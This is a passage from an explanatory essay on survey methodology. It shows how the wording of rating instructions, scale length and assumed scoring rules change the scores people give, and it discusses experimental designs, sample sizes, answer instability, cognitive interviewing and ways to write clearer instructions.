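The 2007 figure comes from 1,733 valid ballots that Balinski and Laraki collected in Orsay, near Paris, and reported in *Election by Majority Judgment* (2011). They asked voters to judge "in conscience" how good a president each candidate would be, with grades from "Excellent" to "to Reject". They wanted an absolute grade that would stay the same if other candidates entered or withdrew. Many voters evidently graded this way, since the highest grade they gave was "Very Good" for 37% and "Good" or lower for another 11%. A third of voters gave their highest grade to two or more candidates, so even a voter who follows the top-item rule may need to give the maximum more than once.

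Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017) report in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* that 2.94% of all grades given on the 0 to 20 scale in 2012 were 20s. With ten candidates, that is an average of 0.29 per ballot, so at most 29% of ballots can have included a 20. French schools mark work on the same scale, so voters may have saved 20 for perfection, as in an exam.

The 2017 ballots in the table allow the fairest comparison, because Baujard and colleagues randomly assigned the two scales to 661 voters in Hérouville, Normandy. The share who gave nobody the maximum doubled on the longer scale, though the scale's length would have made no difference if everyone had followed the top-item rule. Nearly all voters used the lowest grade, so they weren't just avoiding the ends of the scale.

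Rounding could produce this pattern if voters were grading against an ideal. A voter who thinks her favourite is 87% of the way to a perfect candidate would want to give him 2.6 out of 3 or 4.35 out of 5. She has to round 2.6 up to 3, the maximum, but 4.35 down to 4. On a scale from 0 to 100 she could answer 87. A short scale can therefore make people seem to follow the top-item rule when they don't.

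These voters also gave up some influence. A voter who gives her favourite 3 out of 5 and his rival 0 adds three points to his lead instead of five. Sylvain Spinelli, who heads a French association that campaigns for this kind of voting, compares such voters to people "abstaining just a bit". Baujard and colleagues consider the unequal influence a drawback of long scales. Rescaling each ballot to span the full scale would remove it, but would also make a voter who thinks all the candidates are poor look enthusiastic.

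The experimental ballots had no effect on the election, so voters had little reason to exaggerate. More of them would probably use the top grade if the ballots counted. The experiments are therefore a doubtful guide to real elections, but a reasonable one to surveys, where people also usually gain nothing by exaggerating.

It is still surprising that so many voters withheld the top grade when all of the breast cancer patients gave it. The patients were comparing possible results of one kind of operation, so the best result may have seemed a natural top for the scale. Voters were judging whether people were fit to be president, and could easily conclude that none was. The share of people who follow the rule seems to depend heavily on what they are rating, so researchers can't apply the share found in one study to another.

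People also need to see the whole list before they can follow the rule. *Rating Scale Research relevant to score voting* (Smith, 2013), a review by an advocate of score voting, describes American telephone polls in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100 as they heard each name, without knowing who would come next. Someone who gives 100 to the best politician so far has no higher number left for a better one.

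### A wording effect without a change of opinion

If a new wording changes how many people follow the rule that the best item must get the maximum score, it will change the average score even if nobody's judgement changes. In an invented example, everyone thinks the best restaurant on a list deserves 80 out of 100. Those who follow the rule give it 100, and the others give it 80.

Suppose 60% of people follow the rule under plain-language wording and 20% do so under probabilistic wording. The averages are:

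Plain-language wording: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92

Probabilistic wording: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 80 = 84

The two groups' averages were 92 and 84, but nobody in either group gave the restaurant either score or thinks it deserves one of them. The averages alone therefore don't show that probabilistic wording makes people more critical.

More generally, if everyone privately gives the best item a score of j and a share s of them follow the rule, the average is:

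j + s(100 − j)

The wording effect is the difference between the two shares, multiplied by (100 − j). In the example, this is 0.4 × 20, or 8 points. If the best restaurant deserved 50, the same shares would produce averages of 80 and 60, a gap of 20 points. This kind of effect should therefore be largest when even the best item on a list deserves a low score, and disappear when the best item deserves 100.

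The effect on the other restaurants' scores depends on how people follow the rule. Some might raise only their favourite's score, in which case the wording would affect only the top score. Others might raise every score in proportion so that the highest becomes 100. A restaurant that deserves 40 would then get 50 from everyone who follows the rule, and its average across all raters would be 46 under plain-language wording and 42 under probabilistic wording.

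Probabilistic wording could also lead some people to follow a different rule. Suppose 20% of the people who read it give their favourite 100, another 20% think that all their scores must add up to 100, and the rest follow neither rule. If the four restaurants deserve 80, 60, 40 and 20, those who make their scores add up to 100 might give the best one 40. Its average would be:

0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.6 × 80 = 76

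The gap between the wordings would then be 16 points instead of 8, still without any difference of opinion about the food.

The real share of people who follow the top-item rule could just as well be higher under probabilistic wording than under plain-language wording. Bottomley and Doyle varied the rule but not whether people read their scores as probabilities, and the French researchers varied the available grades. To measure the share under each wording, researchers would have to vary the wording and the rule in the same experiment.

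## How can one find out why a wording changed the scores?

An experiment that varies both the wording and the rule for the top item needs six randomly assigned groups. Three groups read a plain-language question, such as "How good is each restaurant, from 0 to 100?" The other three read the same question followed by "You may read your score as a probability." Under each wording, one group reads that the best restaurant must get 100, another reads that no restaurant has to get 100, and the third reads nothing about the rule.

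Suppose again that everyone thinks the best restaurant deserves 80. Suppose also that when the rule isn't in the instructions, 60% of people assume it applies under plain-language wording and 20% do under probabilistic wording. If the wording changes nothing else, the gap in scores between the two wordings should disappear once people are told either that the rule applies or that it doesn't.

Probability language could instead change people's judgement or the question they think they are answering. They might start thinking about the chance of enjoying their next meal, for example, and decide that the best restaurant deserves only 70. These are the averages for the best restaurant under each explanation, with plain-language wording first in each pair:

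| Instructions about the best restaurant | Only the assumed rule changes | Only the judgement or question changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must get 100 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| Need not get 100 | 80 and 80 | 80 and 70 | 80 and 70 |
| No mention | 92 and 84 | 92 and 88 | 92 and 76 |

An ordinary split-sample experiment provides only the bottom row, where the gap has the same direction under all three explanations. The middle row shows whether the wording changes anything besides the assumed rule. If only the assumed rule changes, the gap grows from 0 in the middle row to 8 points in the bottom row, where the instructions don't mention the rule. If only the judgement changes, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, because 60% of people give the best restaurant 100 whatever they think of it.

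The design addresses a general problem in survey experiments, which Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) describe in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. People who learn one detail of an imaginary situation often change their beliefs about other details. For example, calling a country "a democracy" affects where people think it is. A sentence about probability could similarly affect what people assume about the top score, unless the instructions state the rule.

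Stating the rule only helps if people read it. Anyone who is told to give the best restaurant 100 and doesn't has missed or ignored the instruction, so these groups' scores also show how carefully people are reading. When people are told that no restaurant has to get 100, some may take it as a hint that 100 would be too generous. That would lower the averages under both wordings without changing the gap between them, unless the hint is stronger under one wording.

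### Why the second-best score matters

When the best restaurant must get 100, one has to look at the second-best restaurant's score to see a change of opinion. Suppose people think the two restaurants deserve 80 and 60, and they follow the rule by raising all their scores in proportion. The second-best then gets 75. If probabilistic wording lowers the two judgements to 70 and 45, it gets about 64.

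This test can miss a real change. If the judgements fall to 70 and 52.5 instead, both have dropped by an eighth, but the second-best restaurant still gets 75. The test can also give a false alarm. Someone who raises only the favourite's score to 100 leaves the second-best at 60, so a wording that leads more people to do this will lower the second-best's average without changing anyone's opinion. Researchers can catch both problems by looking at the groups that don't have to give any restaurant 100, where the proportional drop would be visible and the false alarm would disappear.

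People will also disagree about which restaurant is best, so researchers can compare each person's second-highest score, counting it as 100 if two restaurants tie for the top.

### How many people does the experiment need?

The number depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, d, and on how widely individual scores vary, which the standard deviation σ measures. For a comparison of two groups, the number of people in each is approximately:

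n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

The 1.96 comes from using a 5% test, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference. The 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power, which means the experiment will detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. With a standard deviation of 25 and a difference of 5 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 25, or about 392 people per group. Six groups of that size need 2,352 people.

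To separate the explanations, researchers also have to test whether the gap between the wordings changes when the instructions don't mention the rule. Statisticians call this change an *interaction*. It depends on four averages instead of two, each with its own random error, so detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 784 people per group. Detecting a 2.5-point interaction takes 3,136. The 8-point interaction in the invented example would take only about 306, but researchers can't count on an effect that large.

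This test is needed even if the gap is significant in one row of the table but not in another. Suppose that, with 392 people per group, the gap is 4 points when the instructions don't mention the rule and 2 points when they say that no restaurant has to get 100. The first gap is statistically significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is only 2 points, with a standard error of about 2.5, so it could easily be due to chance.

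### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

A non-significant result doesn't show that two wordings are interchangeable, because a small experiment can miss a large effect. In an *equivalence test*, researchers first decide how big a difference would matter, say 5 points in either direction, and then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5, they can reject a difference that matters, with a 5% risk of error.

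Suppose the averages differ by 1 point and the standard deviation is 25. With 392 people per group, the interval runs from about −1.9 to 3.9, which is good evidence that the difference is too small to matter. With 100 people per group, it runs from −4.8 to 6.8, which is inconclusive. Groups of 100 could never pass this test, because the interval would be wider than the 10 points allowed. For an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, each group needs about 428 people.

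Researchers have to choose the limit before they see the results, based on how they will use the scores. A 5-point difference may not matter to someone comparing excellent restaurants with terrible ones, but it could matter a lot to someone who recommends every restaurant that scores 70 or more.

### What the averages hide

The share of people who give the maximum score is the most direct evidence about the top-item rule. If the wording changes only the rule people assume, it should affect this share only in the groups whose instructions don't mention the rule.

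Ties and sums help to identify other rules. Someone who gives two restaurants 100 may be following the top-item rule, but can't be dividing up chances that must add up to 100. Someone whose four scores add up to exactly 100 may be dividing up chances, or the total may be a coincidence. The groups with plain-language wording give a rough idea of how often that total occurs by chance. Checking the sum is important even when the instructions say that no restaurant has to get 100, because people could still believe that their scores must add up to a fixed total.

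If more people answered 50 under the probabilistic wording, that would suggest some were using 50 to mean "I don't know" rather than judging the restaurants more harshly.

Researchers can check rank order by comparing the share of people in each group who score restaurant A above restaurant B. If the wording only changes how people turn judgements into numbers, this share should stay about the same. A fall from 70% to 50% would mean that people are judging the restaurants differently or answering another question. An unchanged order is weaker evidence that their judgements stayed the same, since people could think less of every restaurant and still rank them the same way.

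Checking many measures also makes a false alarm more likely. If the wording has no effect, five independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, chance of producing at least one false alarm. Researchers should therefore choose the main comparison in advance and treat the others as clues.

### People change their answers anyway

The same person can answer a question differently even when its wording doesn't change. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026), political scientist Libby Jenke (University of Houston) and social scientist Gary King (Harvard) measured how often this happens.

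In most of Jenke and King's surveys, people chose between two imaginary election candidates. An example in their conference slides describes each candidate by 13 characteristics, including age, party and position on abortion. After choosing, people answered a few similar questions about other candidates and then saw the first pair again, usually with the candidates in swapped positions. On average across 53 surveys, 23.0% of people chose the other candidate the second time, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Jenke and King round the usual rate to 25% and find a similar one in a survey from 1948.

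Earlier researchers usually waited weeks or months before repeating a question, and by then some people had changed their minds or left the survey. Repeating it within minutes avoids both problems, but people might remember their first answer. Few seem to have done so. In an earlier study with the same design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a question twice. Jenke and King also report in their supplementary appendix that people who said they remembered the candidates were no better at recalling which one they had chosen. If some people did remember and tried to be consistent, the true rate of inconsistent answers would be even higher.

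A rate of 23% doesn't mean that a quarter of people have no opinion. If someone picks the same candidate with probability p each time, the chance of two different answers is:

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This equals 0.23 when p is about 0.87. People who favour one candidate 87% of the time would therefore produce the observed rate.

Jenke and King compared four questions from a major American election survey with improved versions, and none of the improvements significantly changed the rate of inconsistent answers. They conclude that much of the inconsistency is part of being human. In one test, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice and asked them to vote for four offices, and 45% did not choose A every time. Some of these people may have split their votes deliberately to spread the risk, so the test doesn't prove that they were answering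 at random.

The rate also varies by question, so 25% can't be assumed for all of them. Hardly anyone changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long, seven-option question about environmental regulation. On a scale from 0 to 100, most people might move by at least a point or two. A researcher studying scores should therefore measure the baseline on the same scale, and in points rather than as the share of people who changed.

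Removing people who answer quickly may not solve the problem either. In Jenke and King's surveys, about half of those who spent two seconds on the question changed their answers, compared with 22% of those who spent ten seconds or more. But *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that, in three controversial moral scenarios, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. Quick answers can be careless, but people can also answer slowly because they find the choice hard.

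### Using the baseline

When different people read each wording, most of the inconsistency in their answers averages out, but it may not near the ends of the scale. Someone who thinks a restaurant deserves 98 can go at most 2 points too high but much further too low, so a wording that makes answers less consistent could lower the best restaurant's average without changing anyone's opinion. Researchers can check whether a wording makes answers less consistent by asking people the same question again under each wording and comparing how much their scores change.

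When the same people answer both wordings, it is essential to know how often they would change their answers even if the wording stayed the same. If 30% choose a different favourite under the second wording, perhaps 23% would have done so anyway, so the new wording may explain only a small part of the changes.

For scores, researchers can compare people who answer the same wording twice with people who answer one wording and then the other. Suppose the typical change (the square root of the average squared change) is 10 points in the first group and 13 in the second. Independent random errors add up in squares, so the part due to the wording is:

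√(13² − 10²) = √69 ≈ 8.3 points

This assumes that people are equally consistent under both wordings. The calculation can reveal an effect that doesn't show in the averages. If probabilistic wording raises half of the scores by 8 points and lowers the other half by 8, the group averages will be identical and will probably pass an equivalence test.

### Asking people what they understood

These figures don't directly show what people thought the question meant. Survey researchers investigate this with *cognitive interviews*, in which people answer a question and then explain how they understood it and chose their answer. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong explain in *Cognitive Interviewing* that the aim is to find out whether the question conveys the meaning the researcher intended. After someone has scored the restaurants, an interviewer could ask what 100 meant, whether any restaurant had to get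 it, and what the score was a probability of. Asking before the scoring would suggest a rule that the person might not have thought of.

Pew Research Center combined such interviews with a split-sample experiment, described in *What We Learned From a Survey Experiment About Global 'Superpowers'* (Silver and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers first interviewed 12 American adults and asked them whether the world was "unipolar", "bipolar" or "multipolar", meaning that it had one, two or at least three superpowers. Some people found these terms confusing, and a couple thought at first that "superpower" meant a supernatural ability. People also found it easier to name superpowers than to say how many there were.

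The researchers therefore wrote a new question asking people to name the superpowers. They defined a superpower as a country that is both militarily and economically dominant, which was how the people they interviewed had described one. But they worried that an empty text box might encourage people to name too many countries, so they tested two versions in March 2026. Pew Research Center's *Which countries do Americans consider global 'superpowers,' and how many are there?* reports that 1,765 of the 3,507 people surveyed were asked directly which countries were superpowers. In the other version, people first said whether there were any, and only those who said yes went on to name them. A news report, *Pew experiment finds question format changes who Americans name as superpowers* (2026), gives the results for both:

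| Answer | Asked directly | Asked first whether any exist |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 57% | 50% |
| China | 44% | 32% |
| Russia | 24% | 14% |
| Three or more countries | 27% | 15% |
| No superpowers | 11% | 14% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

Silver and colleagues conclude that people "answered both questions similarly". The order of the countries was the same, as was the share of people who named exactly one country. But the differences for individual countries were all statistically significant, and the 12-point difference for China is large. It would fail an equivalence test with a limit of 5 points.

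Part of the difference probably comes from the extra people who were unsure, most of whom dropped out at the first question. Among the people who weren't unsure, roughly 70% named the United States in both versions. The versions still differed for China (54% against 44%) and Russia (29% against 19%), so uncertainty doesn't seem to explain those gaps. This is only a rough check, because people who were unsure may differ from the rest.

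The interviews can't explain the remaining gaps, because they took place before the researchers had written either version. They helped the researchers remove a confusing question, but the experiment then showed that the format of its replacement still affected the answers. To find out why, Pew would need to interview people about the two versions it tested. Researchers studying probabilistic wording could likewise interview people before an experiment to find misunderstandings, and afterwards to explain any gap.

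A dozen interviews can reveal a common misunderstanding but can't show how common it is. If 10% of people misread a word, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 12 interviewees will misread it, and if 5% do, the chance is 46%. Hinck, King and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, used a chatbot to interview far more people than usual, and found that people understood some of the most common survey questions very differently from what researchers meant.

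Researchers can also end the main experiment by asking everyone whether they thought the best restaurant had to get 100. If the assumed rule explains the wording effect, more people should say yes under the wording that produced higher scores. But people who gave 100 for another reason may say yes because the rule seems to explain their score. Those who say yes may also be more generous, so comparing their scores with everyone else's doesn't isolate the rule's effect. To measure that effect, researchers still need the groups whose instructions state the rule.

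## How should instructions be written so that scores depend less on wording?

A survey designer can prevent much of the confusion by deciding what the number should measure before writing the instructions. A question about how good a restaurant is could be about the quality of its food, the chance that a diner would enjoy a meal there, or its rank among the restaurants on the list. If the designer doesn't choose one of these, respondents will interpret the question in different ways.

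Instructions should describe a score as a probability only if the designer can specify the event it refers to. "You may read your score as a probability" doesn't specify one. If the score is the chance that a diner will eat at a particular restaurant tonight, people who answer 65 should go about 65% of the time. Later events can't prove a quality rating wrong, so the instructions have to define it through descriptions or comparisons.

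### Saying what the lowest and highest numbers mean

Labels can greatly affect how often people give the top score. Garg and Johari (2018), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems for Online Platforms*, analysed an experiment on a website where clients hire freelancers. For 90 days, clients who finished a job saw an extra question with randomly assigned answer options. When the options were only the numbers 0 to 5, 80.6% of ratings were 5. Other clients saw six options in words, such as a scale from "Terrible" to "Best possible freelancer!" or from "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired". On these worded scales, at most 35.8% of ratings were the top option.

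The top label may not account for the whole effect, because every step on these scales had a label and three of the six labels were favourable. A wider spread of scores isn't necessarily more accurate, though it does leave room to distinguish good freelancers from excellent ones.

A designer can label little more than the ends of a scale from 0 to 100. "The best restaurant you can imagine" and "the best restaurant you have eaten in" set different standards for 100, and the second depends on where a person has eaten. The lowest number also needs a definition. Without one, as the German ladders showed, people may have to guess whether it means failure or only a lack of success.

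### Stating the rules

The instructions should also say whether the best item must get the maximum, whether the scores must add up to a total, and whether two items may share a score, even if none of these restrictions applies. "The best restaurant can get 100 or any lower number" is probably safer than "The best restaurant need not get 100", which may sound like a hint to give it less.

The right scoring rules depend on what the scores are for. Max100 works well for importance weights, but a required maximum doesn't suit quality ratings. If the scores must add up to 100, a running total on the screen can spare people the arithmetic.

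### Practice items and checks

A practice item lets people make mistakes before their answers count. In *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, participants rated descriptions of imaginary lives, partly to get used to the scale. If they rated a clearly better life below a worse one, they could either change the ratings or explain them. Allowing explanations is useful because the participant may have seen something the researchers missed.

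A comprehension check needs a right answer. If the score means a chance, the check could ask, "Suppose you would enjoy three meals out of four at a café. What number would you give it?" Anyone who doesn't answer 75 has misunderstood the scale. This example could also influence later answers, as the examples may have done in the survey about extinction. A designer can test for this by giving a random half of the sample a version in which they would enjoy one meal out of four.

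Dropping everyone who fails the check can create a wording effect. Suppose that 5% of people fail under plain-language wording and 20% under probabilistic wording, and that people who fail tend to give high scores. Dropping them removes more high scores from the probabilistic group, so its average falls further. It is safer to explain the scale again, keep everyone in the main analysis and report how many failed.

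### Does explaining a question improve the answers?

Survey interviewers traditionally leave the meaning of a question to the respondent, so that everyone hears the same words. Since the 1990s, the psychologists Frederick Conrad and Michael Schober have tested what happens when interviewers explain it. In their laboratory experiments, people answered questions about invented situations, so the researchers knew the right answers. For example, people might get a receipt for a floor lamp and have to say whether the buyer had bought any household furniture. The right answer was no, because the official definition leaves out lamps.

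In simple cases, such as a receipt for a table, people nearly always answered correctly without help. In ambiguous cases, accuracy depended on how freely interviewers could explain, as Conrad and Schober report in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today’s and Tomorrow’s Surveys*:

| What interviewers could do | Correct answers in ambiguous cases |
|---|---|
| Explain nothing | 28% |
| Explain in their own words, on request | 55% |
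| Read out the definition, on request | 59% |
| Read out the definition whenever it seemed useful | 66% |
| Explain in their own words whenever it seemed useful | 87% |

Offering help on request was not enough because people often didn't realise they needed it. Even when interviewers had the most freedom to explain, respondents asked for help in only 47% of ambiguous cases. In an online version, respondents clicked for a definition in 83% of ambiguous cases when the instructions told them to use the definitions to make sure they understood, but in only 23% when the instructions just mentioned that definitions were available.

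Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, tested whether explanations also help people answering about their own lives. They had interviewers call 227 Americans twice, about a week apart, with the same questions about their homes and purchases. The first interviewer explained nothing. In the second interview, about half the people, chosen at random, spoke to an interviewer who could explain the questions. Of the purchases these people listed, 95% fitted the official definitions, compared with 57% when the second interviewer explained nothing. With explanations, the typical interview took nine minutes instead of five.

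Much of the time interviewers spent explaining questions made no difference to the answers. In a sample of recorded interviews, people kept their earlier answer in 108 of the 143 cases where the interviewer had explained a question. Putting the definition in the question is quicker if most people make the same mistake. For a question about moving costs, 130 of 139 misunderstandings were about whether to count one's own travel or a move without professional movers. A few extra words could have prevented most of them. But people misunderstood 23 of the 26 parts of the definition of household furniture, which is too many to fit in a question.

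Scores usually express opinions, which have no official answer. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, had interviewers ask 490 Americans ten questions twice in one telephone call. When interviewers could explain terms the second time, people changed 27.8% of their answers to the opinion questions, compared with 19.7% when interviewers could not. Allowing explanations lengthened the repeated questions from 2.4 to 3.4 minutes. Defining the labels on the answer scale raised the share of changed answers from 23% to 40%. Defining words in the question raised it only from 17% to 20%, which could be due to chance.

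Endpoint definitions affect people's answers but do not necessarily improve them. One definition said that driving while drowsy was "extremely risky" if it would cause an accident every time. Few people can mean that when they call something extremely risky. The definition turned a plain-language scale into something close to a probability scale, so it may have changed the question instead of clarifying it. Hubbard and colleagues found the same overall pattern without the drowsy-driving question, but any definition that departs from ordinary usage could change the question in the same way.

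Spiegelman and Conrad (2025), in *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*, tested written and spoken definitions in an online survey of 1,014 people. One question was how many hours of television people had watched in the past week, and its definition excluded streamed programmes. Some people saw the definitions as dense paragraphs, some saw them as a few short points, and some could play a recording, either alone or with the text.

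Short points with a short recording worked best, moving answers by about 0.19 standard deviations in the direction the definitions implied, but the median time for twelve questions rose from 93 seconds to 192. Short points alone provided most of that benefit, moving answers by 0.13 standard deviations with a median time of 160 seconds. Spiegelman and Conrad didn't know how much television anyone had watched, so an answer that left out too much would also have counted as an improvement.

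Many people ignored the definitions. Those who had both text and a short recording played the recording to the end for only 35% of the questions. Those who had only text stayed on the page long enough to read the text 65% of the time when it was written as short points, and 29% of the time when it was a dense paragraph. Short points take less time to read, which explains part of this gap and is also a good reason to use them.

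### Comparing items instead of scoring them

Researchers can rely less on the scale by having people rank the restaurants before scoring them, so that people decide which restaurants are better before deciding by how much. Researchers can then spot scores that contradict the ranking. But ranking takes time, and it may encourage people to space their scores evenly or to give their favourite 100, so the instructions still need to state the scoring rules.

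In a *paired comparison*, people see two items and choose the better one. Nobody has to decide what 65 means or whether the favourite must get 100. Researchers can turn the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength:

P(A chosen over B) = a / (a + b)

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B. If diners choose A over B 75% of the time, A is three times as strong as B. If they also choose B over C 75% of the time, A is nine times as strong as C, and they should choose A over C 90% of the time. Researchers can check that prediction against the actual choices.

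Doubling every strength leaves all these percentages the same, so the choices don't measure absolute level. Four excellent restaurants and four terrible ones could produce the same results. Including a fixed alternative, such as cooking at home, recovers some of this information. A single choice also doesn't show whether a diner prefers A slightly or strongly.

Paired comparisons can take a long time, because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four restaurants make 6 pairs and ten make 45. In a *best-worst choice*, people see several items and pick the best and the worst. With four restaurants, these two picks settle every pair except the middle two. Neither method shows how good any restaurant is in absolute terms.

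Wording can affect comparisons too. People asked "Which restaurant is better?" may choose one with a few brilliant dishes, but if asked "Where are you more likely to enjoy your meal?" they may choose a duller, more dependable one. People also compare inconsistently, as Jenke and King found with pairs of candidates.

### Building a distribution on the screen

When people are uncertain about a quantity, they can show the whole range of possibilities instead of stating a few numbers. In an online experiment, 619 adults watched 100 numbers between 1 and 10 flash past and then predicted another 100 draws from the same source. Some placed 100 virtual balls in ten columns, one column for each number. Others answered direct questions, such as what number would be on the 11th ball if all 100 were in order.

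The average error was 0.9 with the columns and 2.1 with the direct questions. About 60% of the people who answered the direct questions contradicted themselves, for example by putting a lower number on the 75th ball than on the 50th. Columns of balls make that mistake impossible. But even among people whose direct answers were consistent, the errors were 26% larger than with the columns.

These people had just seen the numbers they were describing, so the experiment doesn't show that diners can predict their own enjoyment. The method could still help researchers separate quality from probability. Suppose a diner places 20 balls, each standing for a future dinner, in columns from 0 (terrible) to 10 (excellent). For a decent, dependable restaurant, she puts 2 balls at 4, 4 balls at 6 and 14 balls at 7. The average is 6.5, or a quality score of 65 out of 100, and 90% of the balls are at 6 or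 above, which the researcher can read as a 90% chance of a good dinner.

Placing 20 balls for every restaurant is slow, however, and the designer still has to define the columns.

### Correcting scores with shared reference cases

Researchers can also let people use the scale in their own way and then measure the differences. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed doing this with *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases. Everyone rates the same cases, using the same scale as for the researcher's actual question. Differences in these ratings then show how people's use of the scale differs.

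Suppose two diners read descriptions of a poor, a decent and an excellent dinner, and score them along with a real restaurant:

| Diner | Poor dinner | Decent dinner | Excellent dinner | Real restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Ben | 50 | 70 | 90 | 80 |

Ben's score for the restaurant is 15 points higher than Ana's, but both put it halfway between the decent and excellent dinners. The simplest correction replaces each score with its position among the three cases. A score below the poor dinner becomes 1, a score equal to it becomes 2, a score between the poor and decent dinners becomes 3, and so on up to 7 for a score above the excellent dinner. Ana and Ben both get 5. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* used three cases in this way to convert answers from a five-point scale to a seven-point one.

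This loses a lot of detail on a scale from 0 to 100, since Ben's 71 and 89 would both become 5. Ties can also make the position unclear. If Ben gave 70 to the poor dinner, the decent dinner and the restaurant, the restaurant's position could be 2, 3 or 4.

The correction depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people judge the cases by the same standards they use for whatever they are actually rating. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands a case as describing the same level. *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* explains how both can fail in health surveys. Conscientious people may judge their own health more strictly than other people's, and someone who has had an illness may interpret a description of it differently. Similarly, a vegetarian may not consider a well-cooked steak a decent dinner, even if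 most other people do.

*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions on people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries, using objective measures of mobility and cognition. Both failed in comparisons between countries, which is a serious problem because such comparisons are one of the main reasons for using vignettes. Within countries, vignette equivalence held in some and failed in others. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) noted that written vignettes also make surveys longer and more tiring, and tested pictures as an alternative.

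Some surveys may not need this correction. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) reports that most people space their answers evenly or almost evenly, and that differences in spacing have little to do with social background. These differences should largely average out when researchers compare large groups. But people can space their answers evenly and still start from different levels, as Ana and Ben do.

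### One instruction, rewritten

Here is an instruction with most of the faults described so far:

> Rate these restaurants from 0 to 100, where 100 is best. You may read your score as a probability.

Suppose the researcher decides to measure the chance that a diner would be glad she had gone. The plain-language version can ask for a number of dinners:

> Imagine having dinner at each restaurant on 100 ordinary evenings and paying the bill yourself. After how many of the 100 dinners would you be glad you had gone? Judge each dinner as if it were your next visit. Answer from 0 (none) to 100 (all). If you are unsure how good a restaurant is, give the number you would expect on average. Judge each restaurant separately. The best one can get 100 or any lower number. Your numbers can add up to any total, and two restaurants can get the same number. If you can't judge a restaurant, choose "don't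 know".

The probabilistic version asks for the same quantity under the same rules:

> Imagine having dinner at each restaurant on your next visit, on an ordinary evening, and paying the bill yourself. What is the percentage chance that you would be glad you had gone? 0 means no chance and 100 means certain. If you are unsure how good a restaurant is, allow for that in your answer. Judge each restaurant separately. The best one can get 100 or any lower number. Your numbers can add up to any total, and two restaurants can get the same number. If you can't judge a restaurant, choose "don't know".

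The plain-language question needs the words "on average" for its answer to match the probability. Suppose a diner thinks there is a 60% chance that a restaurant still has its old chef. If it does, she would be glad after 95 dinners out of 100, and if not, after only 20. Her chance of being glad is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20%, or 65%. Without "on average", she might answer the plain-language question with 95, the most likely number.

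Neither version measures how good the food is, because the decent, dependable restaurant should get about 90 in both and a brilliant one might score no higher. A researcher who wants to measure quality should leave out the sentence about probability and define the endpoints in terms of quality.

The two versions could still produce different answers, as questions about numbers of people and questions about probabilities did in the Linda experiments. The researcher should therefore compare them in a split-sample experiment before treating them as interchangeable.

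### Using both versions, or keeping an old one

If two versions of a question about the same quantity produce different answers, and there are no outcomes to show which is more accurate, it makes sense to give each version to a random half of the sample and report both results as well as the combined one. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the separate dates from the two formats are more informative than the combined date alone. The gap between the two results shows only how much these two wordings matter, and other reasonable wordings could produce answers outside that range.

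Splitting the sample between two versions of the instructions makes each result less precise. With 800 people and a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is about 0.9 points for the whole sample and 1.25 for each half. Averaging the results is pointless if the versions measure different things. The average of a quality score of 65 and a 90% chance of enjoyment is 77.5, which measures neither quality nor the chance of enjoyment. If researchers can observe what happens, as Juster did with car purchases, they should use whichever version predicts it better.

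A survey that tracks change over time has a good reason to keep an imperfect wording. If the wording adds 8 points to scores every year, the changes from year to year are still correct, but switching to a better wording would look like a sudden fall of 8 points. For example, someone suggested to the organiser of an online census that people should type a percent sign, so that nobody could confuse 0.5 with 50%. The organiser expected about as many mistakes either way and planned to keep the old format so that answers would stay comparable with those from earlier years.

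The same words can change meaning over time. For many people, "watching television" covers more now than it did before streaming. If a wording no longer measures what researchers need, they can give the old and new versions to random halves of the sample for several rounds before switching.

More than one round is necessary because the gap can change. In the earlier example about the top-item rule, the gap was 8 points when the best restaurant deserved 80. If the restaurant improves enough to deserve 90, the gap shrinks to 4 points, and a researcher who still corrects for 8 will be off by 4.
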